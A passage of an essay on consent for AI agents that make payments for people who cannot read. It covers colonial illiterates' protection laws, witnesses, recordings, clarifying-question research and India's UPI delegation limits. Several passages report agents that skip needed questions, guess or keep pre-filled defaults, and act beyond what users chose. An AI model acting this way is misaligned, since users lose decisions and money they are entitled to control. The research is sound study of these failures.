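The closest legal precedents for Meena's agent are the laws that Britain's West African colonies made about letter-writers, who drafted documents for people unable to write their own. Ghana's law dates from 1912, and its text is in Ghana Law Finder's *Illiterates' Protection Ordinance, 1951 (Cap 262)* (2024). Anyone who writes a document for an illiterate person, whether paid or not, must "clearly and correctly read over and explain" it or have someone else do so. The writer must then have the person sign, make a mark or touch the pen that makes the mark, add his full name and address as the writer, and state any fee. A first offence can bring a fine of up to five pounds or a month in prison. Modern Ghana's *The Act that protects the Illiterate in a contractual agreement* still describes the ordinance as the cornerstone of the country's statutory protection.

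The burden of proof matters as much as the duty to read aloud. In a dispute over family land reported by Ghana Law Finder (2024), the Court of Appeal held that whoever relies on an illiterate person's document must show that someone read it over to them and, if necessary, interpreted it, or that the person understood it. If the same rule applied to Meena, the company would have to prove that the explanation took place. She would not have to prove that it didn't, which would be very hard to do.

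Under section 3 of the Nigerian state laws, by contrast, the writer must put his name and address on the document. Doing so is "equivalent to a statement" that, among other things, the document fully and correctly represents the person's instructions and, if she signed it, that someone first read it over and explained it to her. The section treats the writer's name as evidence of the reading but never directly requires the reading itself. In *Illiterate Protection Law in Nigeria*, Okesola, a Nigerian law lecturer, argues that this could make the law an instrument of fraud, since a writer who merely adds his name creates evidence of an explanation he may never have given. An AI agent that stores "terms explained: yes" at the end of every call produces the same kind of evidence.

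Nigerian courts have mostly read the law in favour of the person it was meant to protect. Okesola describes *S.C.O.A. Zaria v Okon*, in which a man who could sign his name, but not read well enough to follow the document, thought he was signing as a witness for somebody else. The judges said that a writer who benefits from a document can enforce it only if he complied strictly with the law, and that he cannot make up for an omission with his own testimony. A company whose agent draws up a payment and earns a fee from it is much like that writer. In a judgment summarised by Legalpedia, Justice Lewis explained that the requirement to give the writer's address allows people to trace him. For an agent, the equivalent would be the name of the company responsible and the version of the software that handled the call.

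The courts took some time to settle whom the law protects. In an early case reported by Legalpedia, *Mallam Momo Gusan & Anor vs Paterson Zochonis & Co Ltd*, the judge thought it absurd to call a man illiterate because he couldn't read one particular language. The man read Arabic but had signed a guarantee in English. Later, in *Otitoju v Governor of Ondo State* (1994), the Supreme Court of Nigeria endorsed a test based on whether a person can read the language of the document. That test would protect a Syrian pharmacist who can't read a German payment notice. The court added that neither a thumbprint nor a signature proves whether someone can read.

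Both countries exempt lawyers, and Ghana also exempts salaried clerks writing in the course of business. In *Edokpolo & Co. Ltd. v. Samson Ohenhen & Anor*, as summarized by PaulPipar, a bedridden landowner's thumbprint appeared on a fifty-year lease. According to a rival buyer, the landowner had said before he died that he agreed only to a three-year oral lease. Nigeria's Supreme Court gave effect to the written lease, partly because a lawyer had prepared it and so the duty to read it over did not apply. A similar exemption for established AI companies would remove the duty from the businesses that handle most of the calls.

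### Who could be Meena's witness

Her husband might pass ICH's test because he is independent of the company, but that test only covers influence from the people running the trial. If he owns the phone and wants the bill paid, his presence makes it harder to say that she agreed freely. A witness to an agreement with an agent has to be independent of pressure from the household as well as the company.

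Money can also bias a local helper. If a health worker earns something for each mother who joins, she would be a poor witness to the enrolment but a good one to the electricity payment. The reverse is true of a shopkeeper who takes a commission on bill payments.

Since ICH accepts remote witnesses, someone from a consumer organisation or a public helpline could join the call. The witness would need to speak Meena's language and have the approved script open to compare with what the agent tells her. This seems reasonable for a one-time enrolment. For a monthly bill, having the witness attend only the first call, when Meena agrees to the arrangement, would be cheaper.

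The company might prefer to have a second AI listen in instead of a human witness. This would be cheap, and the second AI could catch a missing sentence about the fee. But it would not be impartial if it came from the same company, which profits when the payment goes through and would control both systems. If both used the same speech recognition model, they might also mishear Meena in the same way. A system from another company would be better, as long as the first company doesn't choose and pay for it, though the two systems could still share some errors. A human witness is also personally responsible for a false statement, and a court can question her about what she noticed. With software, the law would have to hold the owner responsible instead.

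### What a recording proves

A recording can settle what people said and in what order. A recording of Meena's conversation would show whether the agent told her that the money would leave at once, whether it answered her question about her husband's wages, and whether she said yes before or after hearing the amount. If someone had recorded the Nigerian landowner's conversation, the court could have heard whether the parties agreed on three years or fifty.

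A recording proves less than a witness does about who was speaking, since a relative can pass for Meena and software can clone her voice. It also doesn't show who was standing beside her. A witness who hears Meena ask about the wages and get no answer can stop the agent before it pays, while a recording only helps her complain afterwards.

If only the company holds the recordings, it can lose those that reflect badly on it or hand over an edited one. It could instead deposit a copy of each recording with the bank or a regulator as soon as the call ends, along with a digital fingerprint. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. A match would show that the recording hadn't changed since the fingerprint was made, but not that it was complete to begin with. The deposit should also include the payment instruction, so that an investigator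 can compare what Meena approved with what the agent sent.

Meena needs a copy too. ICH expects trial participants to receive a copy of the signed form, and the useful equivalent for her is a short clip with the payee, the amount and her answer. On a shared phone, though, other people could play it. She may not mind them hearing about the electricity bill, but a clip of the enrolment call would reveal her pregnancy.

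### A witness hears only the conversation

Critics object that all this shows only that a procedure was followed. In 2004 the paediatrician Bhutta complained that researchers in most foreign-sponsored studies in developing countries put their effort into laborious paperwork instead of making sure that people truly understood. The legal scholar Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that technically adequate disclosure can leave patients with little understanding of the risks and turn consent into "a hollow formality". She wants the law to require comprehension as well. A witness to Meena's call could not know that she had the end of the month in mind.

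Defenders can reply that the rules require a witness to judge only whether the person appeared to understand. ICH's wording is "apparently understood", and a Ghanaian rule on proving deeds, also from Ghana Law Finder, has the person giving evidence swear that a signer who could not read "appeared to understand". Testing also relies on inference, since the tester judges what Meena thinks from what she says. And a witness can hear much of what Millum and Bromwich require, such as whether the agent made clear that it was asking for permission and told Meena how to refuse.

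This reply is sound but limited, because the witness needs a basis for "apparently". If Meena says only yes, the witness can report little more than a calm voice. Someone watching the physician's meetings in Haiti might well have signed for everyone who later failed the examination. Gestures can mislead too. Some trial participants in the Gambia took their thumbprint as a promise to stay in the study, which no witness could have learned by watching them give it. A witness's statement is stronger evidence when, much as in teach-back, the explanation gets Meena talking and the witness can report her words, for instance that she asked whether she could cancel later and the agent told her no.

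Millum and Bromwich accept that witnessing a clear explanation is sometimes not enough. They describe Billy, who is about to join a trial of a brain implant but stares out of the window during the explanation and asks no questions. He may know enough to give valid consent, since he realises that surgeons will open his skull. Millum and Bromwich would still want the researchers to test his understanding, because researchers have a duty of care towards people who have a lot to lose. The duty is weaker when the risks are low. By this reasoning, an agent could pay Meena's usual bill after a clear explanation and a yes, but should test her understanding before transferring most of the household's savings.

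The two views would then often recommend the same test but disagree about what failing it means. Suppose Meena knows how much money is going, to whom and when, but doesn't realise it will leave too little for the rent, and the agent pays anyway. On the research ethics view, if the rent was material to her decision, the agent made the payment without her permission. Millum and Bromwich would say it had her permission but used it carelessly.

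## The view that an agent should stop and ask at each real choice

Suppose Meena explains the payment correctly, a witness hears her agree, and the agent logs in to the electricity company's website to pay the new bill of 1,240 rupees. It also finds a bill for 860 rupees left over from March. The company will cut off the supply on Friday unless someone pays the March bill, while the new bill isn't due for two weeks. Meena has authorised the agent to pay the new bill. If it pays only that bill, she may lose her electricity.

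Neither a comprehension check nor a witness could have prevented this, because nobody on the call knew about the older bill when she said yes. On the third view, the agent should stop when it reaches a choice like this one, describe it, and let her decide.

### Choices that appear only during the task

A user watching the screen might notice the March bill even if the agent didn't mention it, but someone who cannot see or read the screen can't object to a choice she doesn't know about. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Morae*. A blind or low-vision user asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same lowest price, and the agent met the request by picking one of them, without letting the user choose or mentioning that there were other flavours or better ratings.

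Some of these choices involve privacy. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts and argue that consent given once, for one purpose, doesn't fit tasks with many steps. An agent booking a restaurant may give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table, and move on to another, leaving the first provider with the address.

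A real choice is one where the options differ in a way that matters to the user and the agent has no good grounds for guessing which they want, so the view doesn't require a question at every step. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent can infer from a user's history and what only the user can say. An agent asked to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow" can find the restaurant in past bookings, but not how many people are coming. Meena's agent can likewise look up which company supplies her and which account she always pays from, but not whether she would rather clear the March bill or keep 860 rupees for food.

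### How Morae decides when to pause

Morae is a browser-based research agent for blind and low-vision people. At each step, a model that handles text and images receives the user's request, the page's code, a screenshot and the list of actions so far.

The model first separates critical actions from the rest. An action is critical if it involves the user's preferences or reveals information the agent needs to recognise a choice. Sorting the sparkling waters by price would be critical, because the agent can't detect that several share the lowest price until it has sorted them.

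Next, the model writes and answers questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether more than one product fits the request or whether the user has left out a required detail like a travel date. Each answer is "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed", and the step counts as ambiguous if any answer is "yes". The model also checks whether it has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed decision. For example, three prices with no flavours would not be enough.

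A fixed rule then combines these judgements:

| Situation | What Morae does |
|---|---|
| Critical actions remain | Carries them out first |
| The step is ambiguous and there is enough detail | Pauses and asks the user |
| The step is ambiguous but there is too little detail | Gathers more information |
| The step is not ambiguous | Continues with the plan |

Under this rule, Meena's agent would open her account page and find two bills, which makes the step ambiguous. It could not yet tell her how they differ, so it would open both and read the due dates before asking. If it asked as soon as it noticed the ambiguity, its question would be much worse ("There are two bills. Which one?").

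When Morae pauses, it builds a small form with the missing details, the available options and any values already filled in. The form has headings and labelled buttons so screen reader users can move around it. Morae also plays different sounds when it clicks, types, needs an answer or finishes an action.

### The test on 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues tested the pausing rule on 128 tasks with an unclear choice and 128 without one, across 20 websites and apps. For each task with an unclear choice, they marked the step at which an agent should pause. An agent succeeded if it stopped at exactly that step or, when the task needed no pause, completed every step without stopping. Each method attempted every task three times. The strongest competitor was Operator, an agent that OpenAI trained specifically to use a browser.

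| Share of tasks handled correctly | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pause needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| No pause needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| All tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae was clearly better at stopping when it should than at carrying on when it should. About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. The method still did far better than a plain instruction. The same underlying model, when told to pause if the user's preference was unclear and given three examples, handled only 18% of the tasks that needed a pause.

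Morae's small overall lead over Operator depends on the mix of tasks. On these figures, Morae beats Operator only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the team's earlier field study, 38% of the tasks that an agent reported as complete had involved an unclear choice, and with that mix Operator would have come out slightly ahead. However, the score counts an unnecessary question and a wrong purchase equally, although a wrong purchase is worse for most users.

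### Ten blind and low-vision users

Peng and colleagues also asked ten blind and low-vision people to try Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae is built on. The nine tasks included buying the highest-rated beer from a shop, changing a calendar event and inserting page numbers into a document.

With Morae, participants made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with TaxyAI. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. Morae was the slowest, at 129 seconds per task against 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI, but all ten participants preferred it. One said they would be happy to let the agent continue alone, but that other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested letting each person set how often it pauses.

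Pausing probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Morae also played sounds and gave confirmations. Operator ran in a remote browser and showed its work as a stream of images, which a screen reader can't read. Comparing Morae with and without its pauses would have isolated their effect.

The participants were all experienced screen reader users, including software engineers and accessibility consultants. They could reread Morae's form and compare the options at their own pace. Meena would hear the options once, in order, and Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) warn in *EVA-Bench*, a test of phone agents, that too many options would overwhelm a caller's memory. So the study is good evidence that people who can't see a screen want these choices and use them well, but the form wouldn't work on a phone call. A spoken version would have to offer two or three options at a time.

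### Newer agents still ask too little

Morae, which ran on GPT-4o, and Operator, the agent it competed against, both date from 2025. Agents have since become much better at operating apps, but they have improved far less at asking users about their choices.

In October 2026 Ning and colleagues published a test of seven newer models on a simulated iPhone. The agent received a log of 3,051 actions an invented user had taken on the phone, along with 130 requests that each left something out. It could ask the user questions at any point. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required operations but got everything right, including the user's preferences, on only 48% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and no other model asked for more than 26%.

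The researchers examined the failures of two of the models and found that agents skip questions in two ways. Sometimes the agent realises that something is missing and guesses. One model often considered asking in its written reasoning, then decided against it. At other times the agent does not notice that there is a decision to make. One agent, asked to book a return flight without being told the dates, left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. This second failure is more worrying for Meena, because a default looks like an ordinary entry to anyone who later checks whether every field has a value.

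Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual option was no longer available. So Meena's agent is more likely to tell her that a payment has failed than to tell her that the website would let her pay in instalments.

Forcing agents to ask helps, but it also leads to unnecessary questions. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 look for missing details and ask about them before starting, its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and it obtained 85% of what only the user knew, up from 26%. But it asked almost six times as often, and well over half of the details it requested were unnecessary. Because these questions came before the task, they could not deal with anything like the March bill.

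*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 516 tasks in which the agent must clear up an ambiguity, report that something is impossible, or get approval. The best agent succeeded on 49%. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 42%, but on 78% when the researchers supplied all the user's answers in advance, so most of its failures came from the conversation rather than from operating the apps. Asking more often did not reliably help. Some agents asked vague questions that did not mention the problem, and some got a good answer but then forgot an earlier instruction.

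In both tests a language model played the user. It answered every time, and nobody else was waiting to use the phone. But *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in real use. Eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for three weeks, and many failures happened because it carried on when it should have paused to ask. When asked to set custom margins in a document, for instance, it sometimes picked a standard setting.

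Training may narrow the gap. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to weigh the value of asking a question. In one written test, it asked a question in response to 86% of the vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, including the clear ones. Other methods asked roughly as often but were much worse at judging when a question was needed, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it chooses when to ask.

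### When a question is worth asking

A question costs Meena time and attention, and it is worth asking only if it prevents enough harm. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, work out where the line falls for voice agents. Let *p* be the probability that an action is what an authorised user intended, *G* the benefit of doing the right thing, *C* the cost of doing the wrong thing, and *q* the cost of asking. Acting at once is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If a question always settles the matter, asking is worth *G* − *q*. The agent should therefore act without asking only if

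*p* ≥ 1 − *q*/(*G* + *C*).

Latif and colleagues set *G* at 1 and *q* at 0.3. The agent then needs to be 85% sure for a reversible action with a loss of 1 if wrong, and 97% sure for an irreversible action with a loss of 10. Confidence that is high enough for reading out the weather might therefore be too low for placing an order.

The value of *p* depends on whether the agent heard the words correctly, whether they were meant for the agent, and whether the speaker had the authority to ask. If each of these conditions has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, *p* is only about 86%, which is lower than the agent's confidence in the words alone. The speaker's authority matters on a shared phone, since Meena's husband could be the one who says "pay it".

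Latif and colleagues have a second formula for when questions fail, in which the agent does nothing if the user gives no usable answer. If questions get a usable answer only 80% of the time, and there is no penalty for leaving a request undone, the threshold for the irreversible action falls from 97% to about 95%. But an agent paying Meena's bill could fail more dangerously, by reading back a wrong payment that she then approves.

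A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. The agent reads the payment back to Meena, that is, it says aloud what it is about to do so that she can correct it. It is right with probability *p*, and a wrong payment costs her *C*. She accepts a wrong read-back with probability *m*, and if she catches the mistake it costs her nothing. Without the read-back, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*mC*, plus the cost *q* of asking. So asking pays when

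(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*C* > *q*.

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, a wrong payment costs 500 rupees, and being asked a question is as bad for Meena as losing 1 rupee. If she accepts half of the wrong read-backs, asking saves her 12.5 rupees on average, far more than the nuisance. If she accepts 97% of them, asking saves her only 0.75 rupees, less than the nuisance, so the agent might as well not ask. Asking breaks even when she accepts 96%. With 5,000 rupees at stake, asking would still save 7.5 rupees at 97%, so a question before a large transfer can be worthwhile even if she is hardly listening.

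### Habituation to prompts

The main objection to this view is that people who are asked often get into the habit of saying yes. Jenkins and colleagues point out that people have learned to click through cookie banners on websites without reading them, and they expect the same if agents ask for consent to every decision.

The best measurements come from software developers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. The value of *m* depends on how often people approve something they should refuse, and the 97% figure doesn't estimate that because most of the commands were probably harmless.

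Anthropic also measured this. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Meena does. Still, if *m* were 83%, as it was early in the sessions, a read-back in the example above would save 4.25 rupees. At 95%, it would save 1.25 rupees, barely more than the question costs.

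People with no software background did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, and participants approved those 40% of the time. They distinguished between actions, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Eighteen prompts is also not many, and nobody has measured how *m* changes for someone who hears spoken payment questions every month for years.

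Each question makes the next one a little easier to ignore, so an unnecessary question does more harm than wasting a few seconds. The formula above omits this effect because it applies to each question separately. An agent that asks Meena to confirm her name, her district and her electricity company may have used up her attention by the time it asks about the money.

### Questions that "yes" does not answer

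People who favour pausing can accept all of this and still defend their view, because most of the prompts in these studies had a developer allow or block a command rather than make a real choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, prompts showed a command but not what it would do. In 80, the user had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

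Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to more substantive questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This difference may not all be due to attention, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands. In the Morae study, participants' choices also varied much more with Morae than with the other two agents, which would be surprising if they had been accepting whatever option came first.

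The agent could ask Meena, "I found an old bill for 860 rupees. If you don't pay it by Friday, they will cut off your electricity. The new bill is 1,240 rupees, and you have two more weeks to pay it. Should I pay the old one, the new one, or both?" This is better than "I am about to submit the payment. Is that all right?" because if she says "yes" out of habit, the agent will know to ask again. With the other question, it couldn't tell habit from agreement. She might also answer "the first one" out of habit, so the agent should sometimes change the order of the bills, and should repeat her choice with the amount before it pays.

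The question should also mention anything she can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. For minor choices that she can easily reverse, the agent can pick an option and tell her afterwards.

This leaves the agent with a good deal of power, because it decides what counts as a choice and which options to mention. If the company earns a commission on card payments, its agent might never say that paying from a bank account is free. A user who can see the page could spot the omission, but Meena can't. The agent should therefore at least tell her how many options it found and offer to read out the rest, though she would still be relying on it to count honestly.

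The agent also has to be able to reach the user. If it finds the March bill while Meena is on the phone, it can ask her straight away. If it checks her account at night, or while her husband has the phone in another town, it has to call back, wait, or decide without her. For a bill that comes every month, she may prefer to answer the question in advance.

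## The view that limits and trusted helpers should replace repeated consent

Meena can tell the agent in advance, "Pay my electricity bill every month if it's 1,500 rupees or less, and ring me if it's more." Supporters of the fourth view think a limit like this, along with a helper she trusts, would protect her better than a new explanation and question every month.

### Why delegation might protect her better

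People who cannot read already manage much of their business through others. *Intermediated Technology Use in Developing Communities* (Sambasivan et al., 2010) describes three kinds of help in slum neighbourhoods of Bangalore. Some helpers used a phone or computer entirely on another person's behalf, some operated it while the person sat beside them, and some explained what was on it. People also pay through others on UPI, India's instant payment system. According to the *UPI Circle Overview* from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, about 6% of users make a large number of payments, mainly because they also pay for other people.

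A woman who sends her nephew to pay a bill needs to know whether she trusts him, how much he could lose, and how to stop him next time, but not how he pays it. Literate people rely on similar protection. Under US federal law, a cardholder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised credit card charges, even if she never read the card agreement, and somebody else must cover the rest.

A cap protects Meena even when she is tired or distracted, while explanations and questions protect her only if she takes them in. A cap also makes the remaining questions more useful. Suppose her monthly bills run from 900 to 1,900 rupees and exceed 1,500 only in the two hottest months. With a cap of 1,500, the agent calls her twice a year instead of twelve times, and she knows each call means something unusual has happened. This is probably the best answer so far to the problem of people saying yes out of habit.

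The argument depends on a cap on losses, a way to revoke the permission, and an institution that pays when the agent makes a mistake. India already has working versions of the first two.

### How India's payment system sets a limit

NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) lets an account holder authorize someone else to pay from her account. With partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN. With full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to 5,000 rupees each and 15,000 rupees a month. The account holder can set a lower monthly limit, see every payment, and revoke the permission at any time, according to NPCI's *UPI Circle FAQs*.

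In October 2025 NPCI extended the scheme from people to devices and software. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), by the law firm Khaitan & Co, sets out the terms. The same two limits apply, and for the first 24 hours the software can spend no more than 5,000 rupees in total. It can pay only merchants in India, not private individuals. Before each payment, the account holder's bank must check the identity of the device and the user. Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*, adds that the permission lapses after six months without use, and that NPCI had not made clear which devices it would approve.

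A second tool, UPI Reserve Pay, lets a user set aside money for one merchant, who can then take several payments from it. She can set aside up to 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days, according to *Reserve Pay*, a guide for developers from the payment company Cashfree.

| | UPI Circle for software | UPI Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can spend | 5,000 rupees a payment, 15,000 a month | 10,000 rupees in total |
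| Who can receive it | Any merchant in India | One merchant |
| The money until then | Stays available to the user | Blocked |
| When permission ends | On revocation, or after six months without use | On revocation, or after at most 90 days |

Companies have already built on these tools. Cashfree (2025) launched a service that uses Reserve Pay to let people buy things inside a chat. Razorpay (2026), another payment company, began a pilot with NPCI in which a small group of users ordered food and groceries through Anthropic's Claude. The Paypers' *Pine Labs launches P3P agentic payment protocol on UPI* describes a system from the company Pine Labs in which the user authorises a mandate once and the agent can then "browse, select, negotiate, and complete payment" within the mandate's terms.

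NPCI has been preparing a common standard, the Unified Agent Protocol. On 1 September 2026, Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported that the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. It would build on Circle and Reserve Pay, with spending limits, identity checks and a record of what the agent did (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). NPCI had planned to launch it at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September, but told the industry the day before that it was holding the launch back. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), citing five unnamed people, reports that the protocol needs clearance from the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). The concerns included who is liable "when agents go rogue". Two of the five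 expected NPCI to spend the next few months on these concerns before asking for clearance again.

A limit is more useful if outsiders can check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, turns the user's instruction into a digital record called a mandate. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the mandate states what the agent may buy, on what conditions, and until when. The user's device signs it with a private key, a secret number that stays on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this device signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since. If Meena's agent paid 1,800 rupees under a 1,500-rupee mandate, she could prove that it exceeded her limit.

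Like a thumbprint on a page that nobody read to her, the signature doesn't prove that she knew the rule. If her nephew typed 15,000 and told her 1,500, the mandate would still be valid for 15,000.

### What a cap lets through

In *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, Seth (2026) expects people to give commands such as "Pay my electricity bill when it becomes due." Any limit high enough for a genuine bill would also allow a wrong payment of the same size, even though this command seems ideal for a limit because the payee stays the same and the amount varies little.

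The table applies three versions of Meena's rule to some things that could go wrong.

| What happens | Cap of 1,500 rupees | Cap and fixed company | Cap, company and customer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads 1,240 as 12,400 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A fake bill sends 1,240 rupees to a fraudster | Paid | Stopped | Stopped |
| One wrong digit pays a neighbour's bill | Paid | Paid | Stopped |
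| The company misreads her meter and charges 1,400 | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Her sister has already paid in cash, but the company hasn't recorded it | Paid | Paid | Paid |

Limiting payments to a named company and customer number protects the user more than lowering the cap would. But someone must enter the right number at the start, or the agent would pay another customer's bill every month. UPI Circle's published limits concern amounts. When software makes the payment, they also require the payee to be a merchant, but a fraudster registered as a merchant could still receive the money.

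Reserve Pay ties the money to one merchant, which is closer to what Meena needs. But to cover three bills, she might have to block 4,500 rupees that she could otherwise spend on food. She could block one month's money at a time, but then she would have to give permission every month again.

The cap does not recover a wrong payment once it has been sent. Citi's *Agentic Commerce*, a bank's paper in favour of instant payments for agents, lists as an advantage that the money moves "irrevocably and in real-time". That helps a shop, but it means Meena's loss depends on how quickly she notices the mistake. If every payment went astray for three months, a limit of 1,500 rupees a month would hold her loss to 4,500 rupees, while UPI Circle's monthly maximum would allow a loss of 45,000.

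A limit can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. If the agent had paid the new bill of 1,240 rupees first, Meena's cap would have left 260 rupees for the month, too little for the overdue March bill of 860. Unless the agent rang her, the company would have cut her off even though she had the money to pay. So an instruction for when the cap blocks a payment, such as "Ring me if you can't pay something", is as important as the cap itself.

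This view does not fit the maternal health enrolment well. A loss of privacy can't be capped the way a loss of money can be capped at 1,500 rupees, because a single disclosure to the wrong person can do all the damage. Meena could at most specify the recipient in advance and set a date after which the agent may not share anything more.

### Helpers, and what they can take

Meena needs someone to help her set the limit, to hear from the bank and to notice when a payment looks odd. A good helper can do things the agent can't, such as recognising that 1,400 rupees is too much for a house with one fan, but the helper also gets access to her money.

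Informal help often gives away far more access than the task needs. *Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe et al., 2022) studied relatives and friends who help older adults with their banking, and found people sharing passwords and PINs to get things done. This can leave the account holder without privacy or protection. Under the RBI's 2017 rules, a customer who had shared her payment credentials bore the whole loss until she reported it to the bank. Formal delegation is better here because the helper gets his own limit and never needs her PIN.

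India's banking agent system shows the risk of authorisation without reading. Shopkeepers and other local operators pay out cash from people's accounts, often wages or benefits. The customer gives her Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a scanner, while the operator types the amount into his own machine. Her fingerprint shows that she was there, but not that she agreed to the amount, which she may be unable to read. A dishonest operator can withdraw 2,000 rupees and hand over 1,000, or tell her that the scan failed and ask her to press again for a second withdrawal.

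In November 2020 *The Indian Express* reported that middlemen in the state of Jharkhand, working with banking agents and school staff, had siphoned off scholarships meant for poor pupils from religious minorities. The middlemen had collected families' bank details and fingerprints, and some families received only a fraction of the money. Indian police have also arrested gangs who needed no contact with their victims, because they copied fingerprints from land registration documents and made casts of them to withdraw cash.

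A voice agent would remove the operator from the payment, which is an improvement. But if the same operator registers Meena's voice, enters her limit and tells her what the agent has done, he still has most of his old power.

Relatives pose a different problem, because a relative who helps with payments may also be able to monitor them. In UPI Circle, if the account is Meena's, she sets the limit and the agent spends within it. If the account is her husband's, he sets the limit, she spends within it, and he sees every payment. NPCI created Circle partly for people who don't manage their own money, and its FAQs list "supervised spending for those who need it" among the benefits. An older man who fears online fraud may want his daughter to complete his payments, but a woman saving to leave her husband would not want him to see hers.

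Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported in November that the RBI had proposed having a trusted person approve online transfers and had dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay. A second person would help Meena more than an hour's delay if she can't read the alert she would get during that hour. It matters who chooses that person, and whether she can replace him without his approval.

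A designer could reduce these risks by making the limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Meena should be able to stop all payments immediately by saying so, without anyone else's approval. Raising the limit or changing the payee should require approval from both Meena and a second person who neither receives the money nor earns a commission on it, and the change should take effect only after a day. UPI Circle similarly sets a lower limit for the first 24 hours, but this protects only the start of the arrangement.

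### Who pays for the agent's mistake

A human agent can have two kinds of authority to act for another person, the principal. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on what she has told him. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed, based on her own words or conduct. Suppose Meena tells the electricity company that her nephew handles her bills, but privately tells him to spend no more than 1,500 rupees. If he agrees to pay 1,800, the company can probably hold her to it because it did not know about the limit. The nephew owes her for the loss because he broke her instructions.

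An AI agent can bind her in a similar way but can't owe her anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, holds that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. An American in Meena's position therefore couldn't escape a contract merely by showing that she never saw it.

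Section 14 determines whether a contract exists, but not who should compensate the user if her agent made a bad one. Section 10 of the same act lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct them. That could help a customer who says the wrong number to the electricity company's automated phone system. But the section covers the person's own errors, so it is a poor fit when her agent makes the mistake.

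In India, the account holder, not an institution, remains liable under UPI Circle, as Dubey points out. RBI rules entitle customers to prompt reversal and compensation when a transaction fails, and these rules cover payments by software. But a payment to the wrong merchant hasn't technically failed, because the system did what the agent told it to do. Dubey expects disputes over whether the agent exceeded its permission and whether a payment reflected what the user intended. Apetrei reports that NPCI plans a liability framework for the new protocol, with no details yet.

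In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model of a user, an agent's provider and the platform on which the agent works to argue that the provider underinvests in safety when some of the harm falls on others. They propose certifying agents that meet requirements such as explicit authorisation, an audit trail and the user's ability to revoke access. A platform could not turn away a certified agent just for being automated.

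Liability would work more directly. Suppose a company makes a million payments a month and the average error costs 1,000 rupees. Cutting its error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would save 4 million rupees a month. If the company has to refund users, it will spend up to that much on the improvement. If users bear the losses, the company gains only in reputation, which may be worth very little when many of its customers can't tell that anything went wrong.

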